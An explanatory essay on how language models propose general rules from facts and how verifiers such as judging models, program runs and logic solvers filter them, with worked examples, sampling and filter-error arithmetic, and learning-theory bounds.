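# Proposing and checking rules with language models: how candidate rules are generated from facts and how verifiers reject the bad ones

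## Inferring rules from facts, and why proposing is separated from checking

Inductive reasoning is inference from observed cases to a general rule, or to cases that nobody has observed yet. *The Problem of Induction* by Henderson gives the example of bread of a certain appearance, which has nourished people so far, so they infer that the next such loaf will nourish them and that such bread is nourishing in general. For decades, computer programs that made such inferences worked on facts that people had translated into formal logic. More recently, researchers have turned to language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can read a few facts in plain English and write a general rule that might explain them. Many of these rules are wrong, empty or too narrow, so researchers often use one component to propose rules and another to test them.

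Deduction runs in the other direction, from rule to case. If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then the bird must be white. Induction never comes with that guarantee, because its conclusion covers more than its premises do. Ninety-nine white swans in Texas support the claim that all swans are white, and one black swan in New York refutes it, to borrow an example from He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*. (They follow the philosopher Charles Peirce in calling the formation of a hypothesis "abduction", and keep "induction" for testing it. Most writers on language models use "induction" for the whole passage from facts to rule.)

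A *fact* is a single observed case, either a sentence about the world or an input paired with its output. *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences. One set describes how the Venus flytrap, the pitcher plant and the sundew each catch insects, and the rule to find is that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. A *candidate rule* is a general statement, program or logical formula proposed to account for the facts but not yet accepted. The *proposer* is the language model that writes the candidates. A *verifier*, or filter, then accepts, rejects or scores them. It may be another model, an ordinary program or a logic solver.

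### Four candidate rules for three lists

Suppose the facts are three lists of numbers, each with an output: [3,5,8] gives 3, [2,9,4] gives 2, and [6,1,7] gives 6. A proposer might suggest four candidate rules: take the smallest item, take the first item, look up the answer in a table that pairs each of the three lists with its output, and return some item of the list.

| Candidate rule | [3,5,8] → 3 | [2,9,4] → 2 | [6,1,7] → 6 | New list: [8,2,5] → 8 |
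|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the smallest item | 3 | 2 | **1** | **2** |
| Take the first item | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Table of the three answers | 3 | 2 | 6 | no answer |
| Return some item | 3, 5 or 8 | 2, 9 or 4 | 6, 1 or 7 | 8, 2 or 5 |

A candidate is *consistent* if it contradicts none of the observed facts. The smallest-item rule is not, since it gives 1 for [6,1,7], although the first two lists alone provide no evidence against it. The other three candidates are all consistent, so a verifier that tests only for consistency will accept even the useless rule "return some item".

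*Coverage* is the number of observed cases that a rule applies to or accounts for, and researchers count it in different ways. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) defines "observation coverage" as the share of observations that pass when the rule is tested on each one separately. By this measure, the first-item rule and the table score three out of three. The smallest-item rule scores two out of three, which is more useful to someone repairing the rule than just "wrong". "Return some item" is hard to score because it always permits the right answer but never singles it out. If a rule has to account for the output, the coverage of "Return some item" is zero.

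The table has perfect coverage, but it isn't a rule in any interesting sense because it only copies the facts. It lacks *generality*, since it implies nothing about unobserved cases. Yang and colleagues call a rule more general than its facts when it has a wider scope and also entails them. From the fact that cats and dogs make good companions for people, one might conclude that mammals do, or domesticated animals, or animals with four legs. All of these rules go beyond the facts, but they differ on whether they include wolves and hens. A rule can also be too general. For example, "Return some item" applies to every non-empty list but doesn't specify which item to return.

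*Held-out examples* are cases that researchers hide from both the proposer and the verifier, then use to test whether an accepted rule generalizes. The last column of the table shows one. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) makes the same distinction between a rule's training error (its error on the examples it came from) and its generalization error (its error on unseen examples). It adds that an overly specific solution is often trivial to find. The lookup table, for example, has zero training error but takes no insight to write.

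Held-out examples can eliminate some candidate rules, but they can't prove that a remaining one is right. The candidate "return the first item if the list has three items, and otherwise the last" gives the right answer in all four columns, and only a list of another length could show that it is wrong. One can construct a rival like this for any finite set of lists, so the facts never guarantee the rule. Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, for which both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) are correct, although these formulas agree at every whole number n and so are really one rule in two notations. The difficulty comes from rules that agree on the known facts but differ on later cases.

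Most people would reject the rule about three-item lists because it is needlessly complicated, and many rule-learning systems likewise look for the shortest rule that fits. Shortness is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it isn't evidence that a rule is right. The usual defence of choosing the simpler of two rules with equal training error is that it will probably make fewer errors on new cases. Cropper and Dumančić report the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's objection that this principle, taken literally, is provably and empirically false.

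The example also shows why proposing is separated from checking. Checking a candidate took three comparisons. Finding one is harder to mechanize, because there are infinitely many rules about lists and more than one fits the three facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers came to separate the generation of new knowledge from its validation during the 19th century, and later spoke of a "context of discovery" and a "context of justification". In a machine, separating the two steps lets the proposer be wrong most of the time, provided that it is sometimes right and the verifier can identify those cases. If the verifier can't, generating more proposals only produces more plausible mistakes.

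### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, gives this problem a precise form. A system receives background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative examples, and searches for a set of logical rules H. Cropper and Dumančić require H to be *complete*, meaning that B and H together entail every positive example (B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺), and *consistent*, meaning that together they entail no negative example (B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻). For the lists, let f(X,Y) mean "list X gives Y". The positive examples are f([3,5,8],3), f([2,9,4],2) and f([6,1,7],6), and a user might add f([6,1,7],1) as a negative one. If the background knowledge contains a relation head(X,Y), true when Y is the first item of X, then the first-item rule is f(X,Y) :- head(X,Y), where ":-" means "if". The smallest-item rule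 is incomplete, because it misses f([6,1,7],6), and inconsistent, because it entails f([6,1,7],1). "Return some item" is complete, because it entails all three positive examples, along with many other facts. It fails only because one of those facts is the negative example. Without that example it would pass both tests, so how much the consistency test rules out depends on which negative examples the user supplies.

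These systems depend heavily on what people give them. Suppose the task is to return the last letter of a word, from the examples *machine* → e, *learning* → g and *algorithm* → m. A two-line program solves it, using the relations head, tail (the list without its first item) and empty. If the user forgets to supply tail, most systems cannot find that program, because they can use only the relations they receive. Supplying every relation that might help does not solve the problem, because the number of possible rules grows with the vocabulary and irrelevant relations make learning worse. The data must also be in what Cropper and Dumančić call "perfect symbolic form", which images and speech are not. Researchers disagree about whether these systems can handle mislabelled examples. Yang and colleagues list sensitivity to label errors as a weakness, because the final rule has to satisfy every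 fact, whereas Cropper and Dumančić call it a common misconception that such systems cannot cope with them. Cropper and Dumančić have the better case, because most systems relax the two conditions. One of them, Aleph, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. However, most systems do not allow for errors in the background knowledge, where they treat every statement as simply true or false.

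Some of these systems already separated proposing from checking. Popper, which Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), works in three stages called generate, test and constrain. A solver generates a set of rules, the system tests it on the examples, and if the set fails, the system removes related candidates from the search. For instance, if a rule entails a negative example, any more general rule does too, so Popper skips those.

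### What language models changed

*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of old and new proposers, because it keeps the rest of Popper's design roughly fixed. It replaces the solver that generates rules with a language model and leaves the testing to Prolog, a logic programming language. The work is divided this way because earlier research had found language models weak at long chains of relations and at formal consistency, and a logic engine can detect those faults. *ALBI* tested three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 30 standard tasks with noise-free examples. Popper and all three models solved every task. The models averaged 1.4 to 1.7 rounds of proposing and testing, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but they took 334 to 1,632 seconds a task, compared with about 82 for Popper. The tasks come from Popper's own benchmark suite,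 and because Popper solved them all, the models could not beat its success rate. The case for using a language model is modest when the problem has already been put into clean symbols.

It is stronger where nobody has. He and Chen explain that proposing rules takes a large stock of common sense, about weather, physics or social norms, and that writing this down by hand as interlocking symbolic rules took so much work that few projects got beyond toy domains. Language models learn much of it from their training text. They also take raw sentences as input, so a model can read about the pitcher plant without anyone first defining "trap" or declaring that "is able to" and "is capable of" mean the same thing. A symbolic system would treat those two phrases as unrelated symbols.

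Benterki and colleagues partly show how much prior knowledge contributes. They ran every task a second time with the meaningful names of relations, such as "parent", replaced by arbitrary labels. The models still solved every task, but the average number of rounds rose to between 1.9 and 2.6, so the names helped but were not essential, at least on problems of this size. Prior knowledge may also reduce the need for hand-built vocabularies, since a language model can suggest a name and a definition for a concept that the vocabulary lacks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats this as a promising research programme that has not yet produced a finished result.

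A rule in plain language is easier to propose than one in formal logic but harder to check, because what follows from it depends partly on who is reading. He and Chen give the example "Sam is a dragon". A reader using English common sense infers that Sam is dangerous, while a reader using Chinese common sense infers that Sam brings good fortune and a bountiful harvest. In formal logic, readers can infer only what the definitions allow, such as that Sam flies, but they all infer the same thing.

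The proposals are also unreliable. In the 2022 experiments of Yang and colleagues, human evaluators rated 45% of the rules from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as good before any filtering, compared with 9% of the rules made by filling a template at random with phrases from the facts. GPT-J is tiny by present standards, and the figure is now only of historical interest, but even with the 2026 models, Benterki and colleagues report that 40% of their tasks took more than one round. Chen and colleagues list the typical failures: rules that fit the observed cases by accident, rules that hold for common cases but fail on rare ones, and rules that are right in substance but cannot run because of a syntax error.

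Researchers use four main kinds of verifier to catch such failures. The first is a judging model, which reads the rule, usually alongside the facts, and classifies or scores it. The 2022 system used four such models as filters. The second is a known answer, which is available for comparison when the makers of a dataset already have the correct rule or output. The third is a program run, in which the rule is executed on the examples and its outputs are compared with the recorded ones. The fourth is a logic solver, which works out what the rule entails, given the background knowledge.

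The logic solver is the strictest of these. Even so, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts it, formal verification can establish consistency with stated premises but cannot establish that a new concept corresponds to a real regularity in nature. The solver can also miss simpler errors. One task used by Benterki and colleagues had no negative examples. When asked to shorten a correct solution, GPT 5.4 Pro made one of its rules incorrect, and the result still passed every test Prolog ran.

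## What sampling many rules and filtering them can achieve

A proposer that is usually wrong can still be useful if each sample takes little compute. If it generates N rules independently, each right with probability p, then all N are wrong with probability (1−p)ᴺ, and at least one is right with probability 1−(1−p)ᴺ. With p = 0.05 and N = 64, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The number of samples needed for a given chance of success grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. A 95% chance of at least one right rule takes 59 samples when p is 0.05 and 2,995 when p is 0.001.

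No filter can exceed this figure, because a filter only selects from the rules the proposer has generated. Most systems do much worse, because of both the samples and the filter.

### Why real samples fall short

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p across tasks overestimates the success rate. Suppose p is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the rest, for an average of 5%. Sixty-four samples will find a right rule on nearly all of the easier tasks and none of the others, so the success rate is about 50%, not the 96% calculated from the average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar gap on mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27% per try, which would mean 96% success within ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. It reached only 61% because it almost never solved 44 of the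 128 problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 samples per problem, also found many problems whose right answers turned up only rarely.

Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, mixing Gemma-7B with the Llama model added 1.6 points, but would have added 5 if their failures had been independent.

On some tasks p is practically zero. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Python programs that reproduce a hidden yes-or-no rule. In one task the label depended on SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose whole output changes when its input changes slightly. No model's program got beyond about 51% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Drawing a few hundred more samples would not help, because the examples contain no usable hint of the rule.

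Samples also repeat one another. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, on a dataset of hidden rules that transform lists of whole numbers. GPT-4o-mini wrote each candidate rule in English and then as a Python program, and two programs counted as the same rule if they returned the same outputs for the same inputs. On the tasks the model failed, 8 samples contained 2.9 distinct rules on average, and 32 samples contained only 7.9.

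The formula still holds despite this repetition. Independent draws repeat whenever a model puts most of its probability on a few rules, and if those rules are wrong, p is small. But a proposer that avoided its own earlier attempts could try many more distinct rules for the same money.

The obvious way to get more distinct rules is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Lee and colleagues tried seven values between 0 and 2. The number of distinct rules stopped rising at about 1.33, and accuracy stopped improving at 1.0. At the two highest settings, many answers were not valid Python. Excluding the least likely words fixed this, but probably also removed the extra variety.

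Their own method, Mixture of Concepts, first asks the model for a list of elementary concepts that might be relevant to the examples, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting". Because the model writes the whole list in one answer, with the earlier items in its context, it seldom repeats itself. The model then writes a rule for each concept, using the concept as a hint. With eight candidates per task, average accuracy over four datasets rose by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points across four models, and the eight candidates contained 0.4 to 1.0 more distinct rules.

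Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity rather than better reasoning, because the concepts helped little when a model wrote only one rule. This explanation is convincing for three of the four models. But GPT-4o-mini gained 4.0 points with one rule, nearly as much as the 4.5 points it gained with eight, so the concepts may have raised p for that model.

They also describe two problems on which more than 500 ordinary samples all failed, but a set of 64 concept-guided samples included a success. Five hundred failures suggest that p was below about 0.6%. But at 0.6%, a set of 64 ordinary samples would still include a success about a third of the time, and these are two selected cases, so they illustrate the method's promise but are weak evidence for it.

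### What a filter lets through

Suppose that a right rule is somewhere among the candidates. Whether the system ends up with it depends on the filter's two error rates and on the base rate, the share of candidates that are good. Call the base rate b. Let t be the share of good candidates that the filter accepts and f the share of bad candidates that it accepts, so that f is the rate of false acceptance and 1−t the rate of false rejection. Then the share of accepted rules that are right is

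bt / (bt + (1−b)f).

When a filter accepts 95% of good rules and 10% of bad ones, the share of accepted rules that are good depends on how many of the candidates were good. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, the filter accepts 95 good rules and 90 bad ones, so 51% of the accepted rules are good. If only 10 are good, it accepts about 10 good rules and 99 bad ones, and the share falls to 9%. The filter multiplies the odds of good to bad by the ratio of its two acceptance rates, here 9.5. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, reaching 90% would take a ratio of 891, which means accepting about one bad rule in a thousand while still accepting 95% of good ones.

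Error rates vary widely among real filters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies of automatic verifiers, mostly for mathematics and code. In one study, a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, but the wrong answers it was tested on were artificial corruptions, which are perhaps easier to spot. The last two columns below show the results of putting these rates into the formula.

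| Filter | Good accepted | Bad accepted | t/f | Share right if 10% of candidates are good | Share right if 1% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter in the example | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 51% | 9% |
| Language model as verifier | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 22% | 2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30 | 77% | 23% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects 39% of the good answers but still leaves by far the best pool. When a system can draw more samples, rejecting good candidates does less harm than accepting bad ones. Drawing about 1.6 times as many candidates makes up for that loss, but it doesn't remove the bad rules that a lenient filter accepts.

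### Several filters in a row

Requiring a rule to pass several filters can lower f. If k filters make their errors independently, a good rule passes all of them with probability tᵏ and a bad rule with probability fᵏ. Three such filters, each with the error rates above, would accept 86% of good rules, down from 95% with one filter, and 0.1% of bad ones. Even if only one candidate in a hundred were good, 90% of the accepted rules would be good.

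That result depends almost entirely on the filters erring independently. Suppose instead that 5% of bad rules pass every filter, perhaps because they sound plausible, and that the filters err independently on the rest, with each filter still accepting 10% of bad rules overall. Together the three now accept 5% of bad rules, fifty times as many as before, and the share of accepted rules that are right drops from 90% to 15%. Adding a fourth or fifth filter that accepts the same 5% would barely help.

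Language models seem to share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation r, the judges carry as much information as k/(1+(k−1)r) independent ones. The measured r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/r, about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But *Agreement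 Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges comparing pairs of responses, who were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

Systems often take a majority vote among judges instead of requiring all of them to accept, and adding judges can then make the results worse. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the share of right answers among those accepted whenever it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened, narrowly, on a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Going from one judgement to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine judgements cut false acceptances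 by a quarter and helped. Whether adding judges helps depends on how many of the wrong candidates fool most of them, which has to be measured.

### How many wrong rules survive the examples

Testing a rule on m known examples is also a filter, and its rate of false acceptance can be calculated. A wrong rule that gives the right output on 80% of cases passes m randomly drawn examples with probability 0.8ᵐ. Of 64 such rules, on average about 33 pass 3 examples, 7 pass 10, and fewer than one passes 20. If three of the 64 rules are instead right, they make up about a tenth of the rules that pass 3 examples and about four fifths of those that pass 20.

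All this holds only if the proposer generated its rules without access to the examples. Usually it had access to them, so it can write a rule that is sure to pass, like the lookup table for the three lists.

One remedy is to hold some examples back from the proposer. Singhal and colleagues put 100 examples in the prompt and used another 100 to choose among at most five programs. A program that is wrong on more than 4.5% of cases has at most about a 1% chance of passing all 100 held-out examples, so the chance that any of five such programs passes is at most about 5%. Few held-out examples are needed because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules actually proposed. But people with only three examples can't use this method, because the proposer needs all three.

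The alternative is a guarantee that covers every rule the proposer might have written. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani derive it in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on computational learning theory. Choose in advance a language in which a rule is a string of L bits, so that there are at most 2ᴸ rules. A rule whose error is greater than ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1−ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such rule survives, out of the whole language, is therefore at most 2ᴸ·e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

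m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, every surviving rule of L bits has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds however the proposer found the rule, even if it saw the examples, because the bound covers every rule of L bits it could have chosen.

The formula requires many examples even for a short rule. In Python the first-item rule is "return x[0]", which has 11 characters, or 77 bits at seven bits a character. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula requires (53.4 + 3.0)/0.1, or 564 examples. With three examples, it limits the error only to 1,879%, which guarantees nothing. A lookup table does worse, because each new example makes the table longer and so raises the number of examples required. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the same source as the later cases, and a user's three hand-picked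 lists are not.

The result depends on how many rules were candidates before the data arrived, so it doesn't make shortness evidence that a rule is true. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that the derivation uses only the number of rules in the language, and that short rules do well because there are few of them. He constructs an equally small set of enormously long, arbitrary programs, which gets the same kind of guarantee. Limiting length is one of many ways to limit the number of candidates.

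### Why a good prior reduces the number of examples

The figure of 564 comes from giving every string of eleven characters the same probability, although nearly all of them are gibberish. A language model gives sensible code far more probability. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a version of the bound in which each rule has a prior probability P, assigned before anyone sees the examples. The term L ln 2 then becomes ln(1/P). If a model gives the first-item rule a prior of 1 in 100, the number of examples needed falls from 564 to 77. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) expresses the same idea in terms of description length. An ideal code based on the prior uses log₂(1/P) bits for a rule, so the first-item rule now takes 6.6 bits instead of 77.

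Seventy-seven examples is still far more than three, and the bound requires 30 at these settings even for a single rule named in advance. It requires so many because it covers the worst case, regardless of how plausible the rival rules are. Bayes' theorem includes plausibility through prior probabilities. Suppose the first-item rule has a prior of 1 in 100, and all the other rules that fit the three lists have a combined prior of 1 in 1,000. After the three lists, the first-item rule has a probability of 0.01/0.011, or 91%. Such calculations make it less surprising that programs that fit a few examples have usually generalized.

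However, the quality of the answer depends on the prior. Chan and Cotterell found that their language models' poorly calibrated priors limited the accuracy of their method. The bound also cannot use the probability that a model gives a rule after reading the examples, because that would count the same evidence twice.

Prompts are a kind of rule written in words, and work on them gives some evidence that language models make good priors. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) used a language model as the prior over text prompts for an image classifier and obtained surprisingly tight guarantees, even on the large ImageNet dataset. The choice of prior matters even more with little data. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), bounds with an uninformative prior can then become vacuous, like the 1,879% bound above.

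A good prior also makes the search feasible. There are about 10²¹ strings of ten characters, too many to try. If a proposer writes a good program with probability p, around ln(2/δ)/p attempts are enough. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-Thinking wrote at most five programs per task and reached 100% test accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks, including recognizing 100-digit primes. Neural networks trained directly on the labels did little better than chance on several of these tasks, even with 100,000 examples.

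GPT-5-Thinking could use tools to run code before answering, so each of its five programs could be the result of a search rather than a guess. Without tools, the same model reached 100% on only one of the 13 tasks.

Choosing the examples well further reduces the number needed. Chan and Cotterell's system looks for an input whose correct output would best distinguish the programs that are still plausible, and asks the user for that output. If every answer supplies at least one bit of information and the target program has a prior probability of 1 in 100, the system stops after at most six questions. It can stop at the wrong program, but only if a program with a higher prior than the target matches every answer given. On CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden Python functions, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model used alone, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

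### Sampling until something passes

Return to the proposer with p = 0.05 and the filter that accepts 95% of good rules and 10% of bad ones. Sixty-four samples contain a right rule 96% of the time, but the system has to submit one rule, and it can't tell which of the accepted ones is right. Suppose it picks among them at random. Iyengar proves that it then succeeds with probability

(a/s)·(1−(1−s)ᴺ),

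where a = tp is the probability that a sample is both right and accepted, and s = tp + f(1−p) is the probability that it is accepted at all. Here a is 0.0475 and s is 0.1425. Ten samples succeed 26% of the time and 64 samples 33%. A million samples also succeed 33% of the time, because the second factor has reached one and what remains is a/s, the share of accepted rules that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same limit for a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something.

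Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by sampling more. They used the ordinary tests for two sets of short programming tasks as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring the computation used. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and further sampling went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

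*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates this last effect for single tasks. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a quarter of all samples for a task pass, 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if only one in 64 passes, 64% are wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts a task had required, and language models acting as judges underestimated it. A rule that passes only after hundreds of failed attempts therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately.

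Stroebl and colleagues found a higher false positive rate among weaker models, while Iyengar later found a higher one among stronger models on one of the same sets of tasks, because they defined the rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept 1.5% and 31% of their wrong programs, then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

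A filter's error rates change when the proposer changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. Re-tuning the pass mark can help if the verifier gives a score, but pass-or-fail tests have no pass mark to adjust. Across 19 scoring models, Iyengar found that the stronger generator's wrong answers were no longer more likely to pass once each generator had its own pass mark, set to accept 90% of its right answers.

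The right strictness for a filter also depends on the number of candidates. Iyengar studied software agents that repaired real bugs, with a language model scoring each repair. With a single attempt, rejecting every repair that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct repairs and there were no others to use instead. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

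## Four tests for a rule written in words

A person or a model has to read and judge a candidate rule written in plain language, because it can't be run on examples like a program. In 2022, Yang and colleagues built a system called chain-of-language-models, which divides this judgement among four filters. In their account, a good rule agrees with the facts, reflects reality, is more general than the facts and is not trivial, and each filter tests for one of these qualities.

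The proposer receives the facts, instructions and one of four templates: "If __, then __", "There exists __, which __", "If __ and __, then __" or "If __ or __, then __". Given the descriptions of the three insect-eating plants and the first template, the proposer should write the rule about trapping structures. A length check discards very short outputs, nearly all of which were unfinished sentences.

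Each filter is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question. The consistency and generality filters receive both the rule and the facts, because they compare the two, while the reality and triviality filters receive only the rule. Each filter computes a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", and the rule passes if the score is above a cut-off. Yang and colleagues tuned a separate cut-off for each filter because this worked better than using 0.5 for all of them. Although the method is called a "chain", no filter uses another's result, so all four can run at the same time.

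### Where the tests come from

Yang and colleagues took the first three requirements from the philosophy of induction. They added the triviality test because language models often write incomplete or circular sentences.

The generality requirement comes from the idea that induction is "ampliative", a word Norton (2003) uses in *A Little Survey of Induction* for inferences whose conclusions do more than restate the evidence. Someone who checks every metal on a finite list and then writes "all metallic elements conduct electricity" has only summarized the list, and the summary follows deductively. Merrilee Salmon's logic textbook, which Yang and colleagues also cite, makes the same distinction. A rule that goes beyond the facts can still be false. Yang and colleagues count both "the Earth rotates" and "the Earth is the king of the universe" as more general than the fact that the sun rises and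 sets every day.

The consistency requirement resembles what Norton calls hypothetical induction, in which a hypothesis gains support by entailing the evidence. Yang and colleagues require only that a rule be relevant to the facts and not conflict with them. Entailment would be too strict a test, because a rule containing "probably" entails nothing about any particular plant. For the same reason, one carnivorous plant without a trap would not strictly contradict the rule. The filter therefore has to judge how well the rule fits the facts, which is a looser standard than logical consistency.

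The reality requirement is meant to address what Norton calls *indiscriminate confirmation*. If a hypothesis H entails the evidence E, then "H and X" also entails E, whatever X is. So if entailing the evidence were enough for confirmation, the three plants would support "carnivorous plants have trapping structures and the moon is made of cheese" just as well as the first half alone.

Yang and colleagues call their reality filter the "indiscriminate confirmation handler", and it should reject the sentence about the moon. But it solves only part of Norton's problem. If the sentence ended with "and Paris is in France" instead of the claim about cheese, all of it would be true, although the plants provide no evidence about Paris. A filter that receives only the rule can't detect that the facts are irrelevant to half of it. The consistency filter might detect this, since Yang and colleagues gave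 rules a lower consistency label for adding new information.

Norton describes several other cures. One is to require that the evidence would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false, which a controlled experiment tries to ensure. Others are to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, to choose the one that best explains the evidence, or to consider whether a reliable method produced the hypothesis. Choosing the simplest would remove Paris, and the preference for simplicity is more than taste here, because "H and X" can never be more probable than H alone.

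None of the four filters tests for simplicity. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, object that recent evaluations of language models ignore it too, although the simplest valid hypotheses are often the most useful. According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4 classified cases under rules of propositional logic (those built from words like "and", "or" and "not") as well as people did, but the rules it stated tended to be longer than the most probable rule under a Bayesian model, while fitting the data equally well. People may not strongly prefer short rules either, so a strict simplicity test could reject rules that many people would accept.

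### Five rules about carnivorous plants

The table applies the four tests to the rule about trapping structures and to four faulty rules, one for each filter. The bold entry for each faulty rule marks the fault it illustrates.

| Candidate rule | Agrees with the facts | Reflects reality | More general | Not trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
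| If a plant is carnivorous, then it snaps shut on its prey | **no** | no | yes | yes |
| If a plant is carnivorous, then it is native to North America | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| If a plant is a Venus flytrap, then it catches insects with its leaves | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| If a plant is carnivorous, then it is a carnivorous plant | yes | yes | no | **no** |

The snapping rule describes the flytrap but conflicts with the facts about pitcher plants, which drown their prey in a cavity full of liquid. The North American rule doesn't conflict with the three descriptions, because they give a native range only for the flytrap, but it is false because sundews also grow wild in Europe and Australia. The rule about flytraps is true but repeats one of the facts. The last rule would be true of any plant.

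Two of the faulty rules also fail a second test, because the tests overlap. If the facts are true, then a rule that contradicts them is false, so a perfect reality filter would reject every such rule without access to the facts. The consistency filter would still be needed to reject irrelevant rules. "If a plant is a cactus, then it probably stores water" is true, general and not trivial, but it has nothing to do with trapping insects. Similarly, a circular rule implies nothing about unseen plants, so a perfect generality filter would reject it, and the triviality filter would be needed only to reject broken sentences.

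Some duplication among the tests is useful because real filters make mistakes, but it means the four verdicts are not independent. The labelling instructions create some of this overlap. An irrelevant rule gets zero for both consistency and generality, and a rule that introduces something obviously wrong gets zero for both consistency and reality.

### Does the system follow Bayes' theorem?

Yang and colleagues also interpret the four scores using Bayes' theorem. The probability of a rule given the facts is proportional to P(facts | rule) × P(rule), where the first term, the likelihood, is the probability of the facts if the rule is true, and the second is the rule's prior probability. They identify the likelihood with the consistency score times the generality score, and the prior with the reality score times the triviality score. This matches the filters' inputs, since only the consistency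 and generality filters take the facts as input.

The match fails for generality. Suppose someone draws three numbers at random, with replacement, from an unknown set of numbers between 1 and 100, and gets 10, 20 and 30. If the set is the ten multiples of 10, the probability of that sequence is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000. If it is the fifty even numbers, the probability is (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The facts are 125 times less likely under the more general rule. But the even numbers would get a higher generality score, so multiplying by that score moves the result in the wrong direction. If someone picked the examples another way, generality might not lower the likelihood, but there would still be no reason for it to raise the likelihood.

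The system compares each score with its own cut-off instead of multiplying the scores, which can reverse the order that the formula gives. If the cut-off is 0.5 for all four filters, a rule that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45 fails with a product of 0.33, while a rule that scores 0.55 on every filter passes with a product of 0.09.

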